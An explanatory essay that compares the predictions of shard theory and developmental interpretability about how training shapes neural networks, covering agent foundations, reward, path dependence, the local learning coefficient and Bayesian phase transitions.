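# What shard theory and developmental interpretability have predicted about trained networks

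## Agent foundations and the two theories of trained networks

Agent foundations is a branch of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It uses mathematics and philosophy to describe how an ideal reasoner should believe, decide and trust its successors. Much of the work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, before large language models became the main route to capable AI. Two newer research programmes, shard theory (2022) and developmental interpretability (2023), instead study the neural networks that training actually produces. Shard theory is an account of how these networks come to have values. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside them during training.

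### The problems of an ideal agent

*Embedded Agents* (2018), by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses two characters to set out the best-known list of open problems in agent foundations. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, sees it only through the screen, and can hold all of it in his mind. Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can change herself. Existing theories of rational action describe Alexei. The purest of them is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI even in principle, and it does not appear in any of the worlds it considers. "Embedded agency" is the name for a theory that would describe Emmy, which nobody has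 developed yet.

In their longer treatment, *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four areas, which they regard as faces of one problem:

- Decision theory is about what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself one more fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models is about how an agent can represent a world too big to fit inside it.
- Robust delegation is about how an agent can create a more intelligent successor that still serves the original goals.
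- Subsystem alignment is about how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole.

One agent foundations puzzle concerns an agent that can take five dollars or ten and knows its own program. The program searches for a proof that taking five pays more than taking ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If there were a proof of the statement "if the agent takes five, it gets five, and if it takes ten, it gets nothing", the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional with a false premise ("the agent takes ten") is true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a statement is true if provable, one can prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent with enough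 time finds it and takes the five dollars.

The agent in this puzzle is a few lines of handwritten code, with no training data and no past. Demski and Garrabrant come closest to discussing training under the heading of subsystem alignment, where they warn that a search through a rich space of programs may find a program that itself searches for something slightly different. For details they refer readers to Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which the outer search is normally gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. *Embedded Agency* does not specify what form the search takes. To show how hard it is to trust a program from its behaviour alone, Demski and Garrabrant imagine a random program of a given length. They argue that the time one might have to watch it before ruling out a late failure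 grows with its length faster than any computable function.

Gradient descent changes an initial network in small steps rather than picking a program at random. The structure of the finished agent depends on the network it started from, the training data, and the order in which the data arrived. The four problem areas provide little information about which agents this process tends to produce.

This was deliberate. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that in most cases they were not trying to connect a research problem to a specific failure of a real system. They compared their work to science, and described most alignment research as closer to engineering. They worried that developers would build powerful optimizers while still confused about what an agent is, and thought this confusion was unlikely to clear up by itself as systems became more capable.

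### How training builds a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. They start out random, and so the first outputs are useless. Training requires a loss function, which turns the network's errors on a set of examples into a single number. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction and starts again:

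θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Nobody writes the algorithm that the trained network runs. Two runs that differ only in their random starting parameters or in the order of the examples can reach the same loss with different final parameters.

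In reinforcement learning the examples come from the system's own behaviour. A policy network takes in an observation and gives probabilities for actions. The system acts on those probabilities, and the training process hands out a number, the reward. The simplest method of the "policy gradient" family then makes this update:

θ ← θ + η R ∇ log π(a | o)

π(a | o) is the probability the network gave to action a after observation o, and R is the reward that followed. For example, a network might give "left" and "right" equal probability, go left, and earn a reward of 1. If the update acts directly on the two scores behind those probabilities, with a step size of 1, the chance of going left rises from 50% to about 73%. A reward of zero would have changed nothing. The same parameters handle every observation, so the update also affects behavior in situations that the network processes similarly,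 and it may have little effect in others.

Developers of language models combine the two methods. They first train a network by gradient descent to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust what it has learned.

### Shard theory

R appears in the second formula only as a multiplier on the update. The network need not observe it, and nothing in the formula requires the trained network to represent reward or want it. On his site TurnTrout, Alex Turner compares reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data. Turner came to this view after working in the older tradition, where he wrote a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and a series of mathematical posts on why goal-directed agents would tend to seek power. He has since added a warning to the series that many of the posts treat a reward function as if it specified the agent's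 goal, which he now calls wrong.

In early 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, came to think that the usual arguments about AI risk went wrong by asking what *the* goal of an AI would be. Neither saw a good reason to expect a single fixed goal. Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith set out an answer in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of twelve essays that began that July on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, he and Pope started from theories of the brain and meant to explain human values first. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts but not others.

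An overview from the same circle, also called *Shard Theory*, illustrates the idea with a baby and a lollipop. A newborn moves more or less at random until a lollipop ends up on its tongue and the sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit. The circuit crudely strengthens whatever computations were active just beforehand, which happened to include a tendency to reach out when a bright red disk is in view. From then on, seeing a red disk makes reaching more likely, and each further lollipop strengthens the link. The tendency is inactive when no red disk is in view. If crying has sometimes brought a lollipop closer, crying gets stronger too and becomes linked to reaching. The child has now acquired something like a value, tied to a context, without needing the concept of reward.

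In June 2023, Pope explained how this could help with alignment to Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP (2023). Nobody can list everything that people value, and the dangerous omissions are the ones nobody has thought of. Pope compared giving AI systems human values to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces every colour better than a human copyist could, but it misses the texture of the paint and whatever else the photographer did not think to record. A person who paints a copy repeats the process that made the original, and so gets some of those features roughly right without aiming at them. Pope proposed letting AI systems form values by a process as close as possible to the one that forms human values.

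Filan objected that a camera offers much finer control, and asked why researchers shouldn't look for a method that pulls an AI towards whatever goal its makers have in mind. Pope doubted that such a method exists. He also asked how anyone would turn a solution to agent foundations into a working machine, since only deep learning had yet produced systems that could do much. His case assumes that human learning is fundamentally the same kind of process as network training, a great deal of prediction with some reward added. If the resemblance is only loose, training a network does not repeat the process that produced human values, and the painting argument gives no reason to expect the network to acquire the values nobody listed.

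Turner's hope was more modest and relies less on claims about the brain. If an agent's values are a mixture, alignment comes in degrees. An AI with only some shards that favour human welfare would still give it some weight, and developers could increase that weight if they better understood how rewards shape shards. On the classical picture, in which an agent pursues one goal to the limit, a slightly wrong goal could be as bad as a completely wrong one.

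### Developmental interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, usually takes a finished network apart and looks for "circuits", groups of parameters that together carry out a recognisable computation. In July 2023, after a first summit between alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, 2023) proposed studying how the network forms during training instead. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains a grown organism by following the main steps from the embryo. Murfet is a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Hoogland and van Wingerden work at Timaeus, the research organisation behind the programme.

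The analogy depends on different networks sharing regularities, which Hoogland and colleagues hoped to find. Every mouse is unique, but the organs of all mice fit together in the same way, and biology could not be a science without that regularity. Hoogland and colleagues also expected much of the important structure in networks to form at phase transitions, sudden changes in what a network has learned, so that its development could be read as a sequence of distinct steps. They planned to define and measure these changes using singular learning theory (SLT), the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe's theory of learning in models such as neural networks. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a small-scale example of the biological picture. It followed the components of a small language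 model through training and described how they become different from one another and take on specialised jobs, much as cells do.

The stated aim of *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) was to develop tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. At the least, these tools would show other researchers when during training, and where in the network, to look. At best, developers could stop a training run as a capacity for deception began to form, or prevent it from forming. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. He commented that while a network changes slowly, people can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to react. That extrapolation fails when the change is sudden, so he thought sudden changes were the ones safety researchers most need to catch.

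The term "developmental interpretability" has since acquired a wider meaning. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) uses it for the general shift from dissecting finished models to studying the training process, and includes several methods that do not draw on singular learning theory (SLT).

### What counts as a successful prediction

A correct prediction supports a theory if the theory's supporters made it before the result was known, if it could have been wrong, and if a rival view led people to expect something else. Explaining a result that everyone already knew is weaker evidence.

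Both programmes supplied material for such a test. The overview *Shard Theory* separates predictions from "retrodictions", which explain things already known. For example, most people who understand what heroin does to the brain's reward circuits avoid it. Shard theory explains this neatly, because a person's present values would lose influence if a drug habit took hold, so those values steer the person away. But this fact was familiar long before 2022, and someone who already knows a fact can usually find a way to explain it. The same applies to Turner's example that people care more about those they can see. The overview also acknowledges a fact that does not fit the theory. People get better with age at learning from their mistakes, which is odd if a crude inborn circuit determines what to reinforce. The overview concedes that such puzzles might well falsify the theory, and it gives the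 whole attempt a less than even chance of success.

The overview names two rival views. In the first, training leaves an agent with a single goal, which is an arbitrary proxy for what the designers wanted. In the second, the agent always pursues reinforcement itself. An agent with several goals, each active in different circumstances, would be evidence against both views.

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways their programme could fail. Phase transitions might account for only a small part of what a network learns, or they might happen so constantly that picking them out simplifies nothing. Each transition might involve nearly the whole network, or the structures that form might be too isolated from one another to give an understanding of the finished model. They set aside the first six months to check the basic ideas, beginning with a library of known examples.

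The rival to developmental interpretability is harder to identify, because the plainest alternative is to do much the same thing without singular learning theory (SLT). The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra had already suggested that anyone who analyses a trained model should repeat the analysis on copies saved earlier in training. When a reader pointed out the resemblance, Hoogland replied that the main difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. Finding that a network learns in stages is therefore not evidence for SLT in particular, since Saphra's method could have found the same stages. Evidence for SLT has to come from something that only SLT gave reason to expect, such as when a stage occurs or which kind of solution replaces another.

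Tools call for similar care, because a tool can be useful without confirming the theory that inspired it. In the transitions that SLT describes, the most probable solution changes as data accumulate, whereas a training run is one path through parameter space. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes people see in training are transitions in SLT's sense. A quantity borrowed from SLT could therefore reliably signal changes inside a network even if that conjecture were false.

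## What shard theory committed itself to

*Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (December 2022), by the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC), gives the clearest list of shard theory's claims, though Chan had reservations about all nine. He had discussed the theory several times with Turner and received detailed comments from Charles Foster, who co-wrote the founding essays. But Chan did not belong to the group and warned that he was probably misrepresenting its beliefs in a few places, so some of the theses may commit Pope and Turner to more than they meant.

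The nine differ in how much evidence could hurt them:

| Thesis | What would count against it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents are best understood as collections of shards. | A single goal that explains a trained agent's choices in every context | Too vague without a definition of a shard |
| 2. Most shards respond to concepts in the agent's model of the world, not to raw sensations. | Agents that have the right concept but act on a surface cue | Testable |
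| 3. Shards influence a planner and do not pick actions directly. | Learned tendencies that push actions directly, in an agent that can plan | Too vague |
| 4. Trained agents mostly do not aim at reward. | Agents that pursue the reward signal itself across many situations | Testable |
| 5. Shards that plan ahead end up in control. | Simple habits that keep their influence through long training | Too vague, since it sets no time limit |
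| 6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path of its training and little on the network's architecture. | The same values after a different sequence of experiences, or different values in two architectures after the same one | Testable |
| 7. Developers can learn to produce chosen values reliably by choosing the schedule of rewards. | Repeated failure to forecast an agent's values from its training plan | Too vague, since it sets no deadline |
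| 8. Goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations) is not a separate problem. | No observation, only a better way of dividing up the work | Framing |
| 9. Shard theory is a good account of how people form values. | Specific values that nothing in a person's history of rewards could explain | Testable |

### Claims that evidence could refute

In the comments on Chan's post, a defender of shard theory put numbers on the claim about reward, giving a 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding mainly on the basis of something very close to reward and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. So a model that sometimes seeks reward does not refute the claim. Turner has also pointed out that the claim need not imply anything about separate, context-dependent parts inside a network, so evidence for it is not by itself evidence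 for shards.

On AXRP, Pope described a result that bears on the idea that shards attach to concepts. Researchers took language models that already represented whether one sentence logically implies another and trained them further to classify sentence pairs on that basis. Depending on the training examples, a model could come to rely on how many words the two sentences shared, in which case it classified the training data perfectly but failed on data of a different kind. Pope took this as a sign that networks hold many overlapping features, which fits a theory of many shards. But the result also shows that training can tie a decision to a surface cue even when the right concept is available. The models were classifiers, not agents, so this does not refute the idea about shards, but it suggests that having a concept is not enough for a learned tendency to attach to it.

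Everyone accepts some path dependence. Chan gave the example of an agent that expects the worst of any option it has not tried and always takes the best option it knows. Once an option has yielded any reward, the agent repeats it forever. Shard theorists expected path dependence to be large under almost all current methods of reinforcement learning. Chan expected less of it, because training on many varied tasks pushes an agent to drop values that reduce its reward, and because pretraining on large amounts of data should fix many exploration failures.

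In a later addendum to the AXRP transcript, Pope argued that deep learning is not very delicate or dependent on order, which is in tension with the thesis. He cited an experiment in which image classifiers with different architectures learned to recognise images in much the same order. The two positions are compatible if sensitivity to order depends on where the data come from. A classifier receives a fixed set of images, whereas an agent's early choices affect what it experiences next, so a small accident can grow. But Pope used the classifier result to argue that lessons from small alignment experiments will carry over to larger systems. On this reading, his argument is weakest for agents trained by reinforcement, which shard theory is mainly about.

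The classifiers support the other half of the thesis, that architecture matters little, but Chan gave a counterexample from networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. These networks solve the problem using waves. A small transformer, the architecture behind language models, used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler network with about as many parameters used up to 50. The networks had learned different mechanisms for the same task, and Chan expected such networks to generalise differently. Neither example involves anything like a value, and Chan said he was confused about the question.

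The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that many human values are heritable, which he thought contradicted a theory in which people learn their values from experience. Defenders replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution can hardly have built mathematics into the brain. They suggested that genes might instead affect how fast some brain regions learn, or how they are wired at birth. That is plausible, but it means that heritability in general can no longer count against the theory. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, one defender recommended attacking the theory's assumptions, saying that it would fail if the brain did not learn by reinforcement, or if evolution had built most human values as separate modules.

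Pope and Turner reported that an experiment on pigeons seemed to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy. They added that they might have applied the theory wrongly, which shows how much applying it depends on judgment. In *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024), ErisApprentice compared the theory with research on learning in psychology and neuroscience. ErisApprentice found that the theory's emphasis on context fitted conditioning well, but that it left out top-down influence, which may make the learning of values less local than the theory implies.

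### Claims too loose to fail

Chan could find neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for picking out the shards in a given agent. Without either, almost any behaviour can be attributed to some combination of shards. He thought a formal definition, even a toy one, should be a priority.

The claim about planning has a similar gap. Pope and Turner described shards as "bidding" for plans. A juice shard, for instance, makes a child more likely to carry out plans that end in juice. Chan noted that they did not specify what form a bid takes, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. On AXRP, Filan asked Pope whether the same shard can both propose plans and judge them. Pope declined to answer because he thought he would be making something up without evidence, so experimenters have no claim to test on this question.

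Planning shards are supposed to take over by steering the agent away from situations that would reinforce other shards. Someone who wants to be healthy, for example, may avoid the sweet shop, so the habit of buying sweets gets no further reinforcement. Chan offered a toy model in which each shard has a score and the agent follows a shard with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If two shards have equal scores, the agent follows each half the time. If the planning shard's score then rises by 3 while the other's stays the same, the agent follows the other only about 5% of the time. The result depends on the assumption that the weaker shard is never reinforced again. A habit that is still reinforced occasionally could survive for a long time, and nobody specified how long it would have to survive to count against the prediction.

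Chan agreed that some schedule of rewards would, in principle, reliably produce given values, but he doubted that anyone could find it in practice. In the addition experiments, transformers trained on the same complete dataset at every step still learned different frequencies when their random starting points differed. By Chan's account, shard theorists allowed that the method might not be ready before AI transforms the world, so a lack of success so far does not refute them. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, set a stricter standard. Its stated aim was to predict specific learned values from the rewards an agent receives, and Udell promised that later posts would register predictions before the experiments.

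The thesis about goal misgeneralization concerns how to divide up alignment research. Researchers often separate choosing a good objective ("outer" alignment) from getting the agent to pursue it ("inner" alignment). Shard theorists answered that errors of the two kinds can cancel out, since an imperfect reward may still produce an agent with good values. No experiment can show that the division is false. Chan agreed that it is not very clean but still found it useful, because it lets researchers work on supervising AI systems without having to solve the problem of unintended goals at the same time.

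### The forecasts its supporters made

Turner came closest to a forecast about a particular network. He imagined an agent that learns by reinforcement to solve mazes, always starting on the left, with a red exit somewhere in the right half. He thought the trained network might contain one component that makes moves to the right more likely and another that makes moves towards red things more likely, and did not expect it simply to search for a route to the end of every maze. He expected the agent to go right competently in a maze with nothing red, and to go just as competently towards red squares if it could see them.

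Half of this forecast was close to a known result. In earlier research, an agent trained to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze still went to the corner when the experimenters moved the cheese. The new part was that two competent tendencies would coexist, each tied to its own context. Turner also hedged the forecast, writing that the network "may" have these parts. The forecast does not fit the thesis about planning, because the components he described act directly on the probabilities of actions. Either that thesis applies only to more sophisticated agents, or Chan stated it more generally than Turner would have.

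Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, predicts more broadly that simple agents should pick up many of the cues that accompany reward in training, as long as the network can represent them. As in the lollipop example, reward strengthens whatever was active just beforehand, useful or not. A computation that often helps bring about reward is strengthened repeatedly, and others build up around it. A random twitch that happened to come before a reward isn't strengthened consistently, and survives at most as a tic. This prediction conflicts with the view that training leaves an agent with one arbitrary proxy for what its designers wanted.

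In the predictions section of his AXRP interview, Pope stood by two forecasts about AI. One was that nobody will find a way of building AI that is qualitatively better than combining self-supervised learning (predicting parts of the data from other parts, as in pretraining) with reinforcement learning. He said researchers had tried replacing gradient descent with evolution, simulated annealing and more elaborate calculus, and he thought they got worse versions of the same thing. But he also expected that a new method with no explicit loss function would, on close inspection, turn out to be equivalent to deep learning. This makes the forecast hard to disprove, because a supporter can classify any successful rival as a form of deep learning.

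Filan then asked whether Pope predicted that future systems will not pursue roughly the same thing regardless of context. Pope said yes, adding that people could perhaps build a system that did, but they would find it useless. His example was a language model overtrained to produce cheerful text. It turned every conversation towards a wedding party, and when it could not find a connection, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding. Filan replied that steering every conversation to weddings takes flexibility. This is a good objection, because a system can be flexible about means while its goal stays fixed. Taken literally, the forecast was also false when Pope made it, since a chess program tries to win from every position and is useful. Pope presumably meant general-purpose systems, for which it is a real forecast.

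Pope conceded that most of the theory's successes were explanations of things people already knew about humans. He also counted in its favour the resemblance between the brain's learning and the best methods in deep learning, and the way language models' "values" change with the prompt, but both were familiar by the time of the interview. On safety, he said the theory gives a reason to think that current training methods can produce real values. It cannot guarantee good ones, because some people are evil and the theory has to account for them too.

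### Whether it is a theory, and whether it is new

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, has written that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates the default assumption of many machine learning researchers that a neural network is a set of heuristics. Jacy Reese Anthis reached a similar but milder conclusion. He compared Pope and Turner's work to the diagrams statisticians use to describe cause and effect, which help people state causal theories clearly but are not a theory of anything in particular. He also thought the founding essay would lose very little if "value" replaced "shard".

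Turner partly agreed. He told Anthis that calling it a "theory" may have been a mistake, since the work had not reached the stage of precise predictions, and he offered the red-exit forecast as an informal prediction. He replied to Ngo that the default view sounded to him like a collection of shallow statistical functions. He instead had in mind heuristics that connect and build on one another until they amount to intelligence, and he wanted to know how that happens during training.

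This difference is real, but it depends most on the least developed part of the theory. One commenter observed that shards begin as simple rules, such as going to a diamond if there is one nearby, and end up as something like agents that negotiate with each other. The theory doesn't explain what happens in between, and Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. Until it is filled, the theory can accommodate an agent at almost any level of sophistication. Turner later wrote that he had burned out before he could publish more than the basics, and had decided to look for experimental results.

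Turner also said that shard theory rules some things out. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, people obeyed cruel instructions from an official-looking experimenter. Turner explained this by their long history of reward for deferring to authority, and said it would count heavily against shard theory if people became unusually deferential around chihuahuas. Pope made the same point on AXRP with tall sunflowers, which do not make people anxious, as expected if nothing in people's history of reward would lead to that anxiety. These examples show that the theory rules something out, but almost any theory in which people learn from experience rules out the same things, so they do not favour shard theory over the alternatives.

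A reviewer of the founding essay thought that most of its claims were true or nearly true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. The reviewer said they had already been covered by earlier work on predictive processing (the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input) and on the mind as a collection of agents. The new claims seemed confused to the reviewer, who also thought the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find. The reviewer credited Pope and Turner with bringing the ideas to a much wider group of alignment researchers.

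There is good evidence for the charge of unoriginality. In a comment on Chan's post, a writer pointed out that their older series on "subagents" already described parts of the mind that send competing bids to a selection mechanism, with past reinforcement affecting which bid wins. Chan apologised for not having reviewed that work. Another reader noticed that neuroscientists describe the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish, in nearly the same terms. Different regions bid for actions such as fleeing or mating, while a set of structures called the basal ganglia keeps every action switched off by default. One of those structures, the striatum, selects the strongest bid, and only that action goes ahead. That reader took the similarity as a point in the theory's favour. It does make the theory more believable, but it also means that evidence for competing bids supports several older theories just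 as well.

### Three forecasts for one agent

Turner's maze agent can show how the rival views differ. Suppose it has finished training and enters mazes unlike any it has seen. It might be a planner with the single goal of reaching red things, a set of shallow heuristics such as "step right if the way is open" and "step towards red", or an agent with Turner's two shards.

In a maze with nothing red in it, the planner has no target and no reason to prefer the right. An agent with shallow heuristics goes right until it gets stuck at a dead end. An agent with shards should find its way around the dead end and reach the right-hand side.

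A planner whose single goal was to reach the right-hand side would pass that test, but it would ignore a red square placed on the left. An agent with shards should go to the square if the square activates its tendency towards red, and otherwise go right. To separate shards from shallow heuristics, an experimenter can put the red square behind a wall, so that the agent must first move away from the square to reach it. Shallow heuristics would push the agent against the wall. A planner whose goal was to reach red would take the detour, and so should an agent with a competent shard. But the difference is a matter of degree, and Turner did not say how many detours an agent must manage before its heuristics no longer count as shallow.

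The hardest alternative explanation to exclude is a planner that values both red squares and the right-hand side, because it could pass every test so far. Its consistency should distinguish it from an agent with shards. Pope used the example of hiding a packet of Oreos from oneself. Someone who weighed biscuits against fitness on a fixed scale would have no reason to hide them, but hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a desire that is otherwise inactive. The equivalent test in a maze would use two layouts in which the walk to the red square is equally long, but the square is much closer in a straight line in one of them. If everything else is equal, the planner should treat the two alike, since only the length of the walk affects what it gives up. An agent with a shard that responds to nearness should choose red more often when the square is closer. Turner's forecast did not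 specify which features of a maze activate the tendency towards red, so an experimenter would have to settle that before running the test.

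## What singular learning theory predicts about training

Singular learning theory (SLT) gives developmental interpretability exact definitions and theorems, which shard theory lacks. But the theorems describe Bayesian learning, an ideal procedure that requires far too much computation for large networks, and developers use gradient descent instead. Much of the dispute over SLT's predictions is about how much of the theory applies to gradient descent.

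### Measuring the complexity of a solution

Many parameter settings of a neural network compute the same function. If a network multiplies a neuron's output by zero, for instance, the weights leading into that neuron can take any values without affecting the result. Counting parameters, as classical statistics does, is therefore a poor way to measure a network's complexity. Watanabe built singular learning theory (SLT) for models like this. It measures a solution's complexity by the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when the parameters can move more freely without raising the loss.

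Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain λ in terms of volume. Start at a solution, where the loss is at a local minimum, and allow the loss to rise by a small amount ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings that stay within this allowance. In the simplest case, as ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks as a power of ε, and λ is that power:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

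Suppose a network has a single parameter w, and its loss is w². The loss stays below ε while w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent on ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the interval tenfold for w² but only about threefold for w⁴.

The flatter loss counts as simpler because specifying a good enough value of w takes less information. Lau and colleagues show that λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. That is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. Murfet gives a larger example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). If the loss is the sum of the squares of ten parameters, λ is 5, but if only eight of those parameters affect the loss, λ is 4.

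Different solutions in the same network can have different coefficients, so researchers usually use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes the neighbourhood of one solution. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that widening this neighbourhood can lower the coefficient but never raise it.

### Why the preferred solution changes suddenly

A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a probability and revises it with each new example. After n examples, a setting's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss. A setting whose loss is 1/n worse than the best one nearby loses only a factor of e, about 2.7, while much worse settings become negligible. The settings that still matter around a solution therefore fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and their combined probability is roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of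 this is the solution's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The solution with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. The penalty for inaccuracy, nL, grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, whereas the penalty for complexity, λ log n, grows much more slowly. A simple but inaccurate solution can therefore be the most probable when there are few examples, then become less probable than a more complex, accurate one as n grows.

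For example, suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 25:

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 263 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,130 | A |
| 19,800 | 2,029 | 2,029 | Neither |
| 50,000 | 5,054 | 4,770 | B |

The switch, called a Bayesian phase transition, is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 19,000 examples A is still about 1,100 times as probable as B, but by 20,500 B is about 600 times as probable as A. The formula leaves out smaller terms that also affect when the switch happens. If they added 10 to B's free energy, the switch would come about 1,100 examples later.

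Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network with 18 parameters. The network is trained to reconstruct six inputs after compressing them into two hidden units. It gives each input a direction in a plane, and in many solutions these directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one input and has a loss of about 0.069 with λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six and has a loss of about 0.048 with λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because representing the sixth input constrains three more parameters.

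The formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled solutions in proportion to their Bayesian probability, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. This is good evidence for the formula, since they had derived both coefficients mathematically instead of fitting them to the result. It also shows that a theorem about very large numbers of examples can be accurate with a few hundred, at least in a tiny network.

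### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

If gradient descent behaves enough like Bayesian learning, a network should learn in stages, staying near one solution for a while and then moving quickly to another. Most moves should lower the loss and raise complexity, because accuracy matters more relative to simplicity as the amount of data grows. But the formula favours the lower λ when two solutions have the same loss, so complexity could also fall in some stages while the loss stays flat. Murfet made this last prediction in mid-2023.

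The boundaries between stages should also be visible in the LLC. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) placed them at plateaus in the LLC curve, where the LLC briefly stops rising or falling. The paper described the connection with Bayesian learning as an analogy.

Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent had no rigorous justification. One problem is that n in the formula counts examples, but a training run may go through the same dataset many times, and nobody has worked out how training steps correspond to n. The formula therefore cannot be used to predict when a stage will occur in an ordinary training run, although correct predictions of timing would be some of the best evidence for SLT.

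Another problem is that gradient descent has to travel from one solution to the next. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability to a distant solution, but a training run may never get there. Chen and colleagues call a fast move along the training path a dynamical transition, to distinguish it from the Bayesian kind. In their toy network, they saw gradient descent reach the pentagon but never go on to the hexagon. They suggested the move might be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

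"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Most of the observed dynamical transitions fit the hypothesis, and the analysis was inconclusive for two. The hexagon's absence from training does not refute the hypothesis, which allows for Bayesian transitions that never happen in training. But it does show that the free energy formula alone cannot predict which solutions a network will reach.

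Later work has partly closed the gap. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent approximates sampling from a version of the Bayesian distribution. The steps must be small, each batch must be a small part of the dataset, and the pattern of gradient noise must change slowly as the parameters move. The approximation concerns where training settles in the long run. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that this depends on the order in which the limits of infinite time and zero noise are taken. Given unlimited time, a learner with even slight noise will eventually escape from a poor solution, but a learner with no noise can stay there forever.

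Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, offers a reason noisy gradient descent might drift towards simpler solutions. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero along two crossing lines, y = 0 and x = 0. It rises like y² near the first line, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 there, and like x⁴ near the second, so λ is 1/4. Larsson calculates that a learner starting on the line y = 0 wanders until it reaches the crossing, then moves onto the line x = 0 and stays there.

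This is some evidence for the forecast that complexity falls while loss stays flat. Every point on both lines has the same loss, so the result is not evidence for or against the more common forecast, in which a network's loss falls as its complexity rises. Larsson also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction and has not proved that the real process converges to the one in the calculation.

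The link between singular learning theory (SLT) and training by stochastic gradient descent was still unproved in 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites a derivation of stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, but describes SLT as exact only for Bayesian learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the connection between SLT and staged training conjectural. Researchers often treat the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as a small Bayesian model, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) does. This lets them measure real networks, but it does not show that training moves between those neighbourhoods as a Bayesian learner would.

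### Whether S-shaped curves are phase transitions

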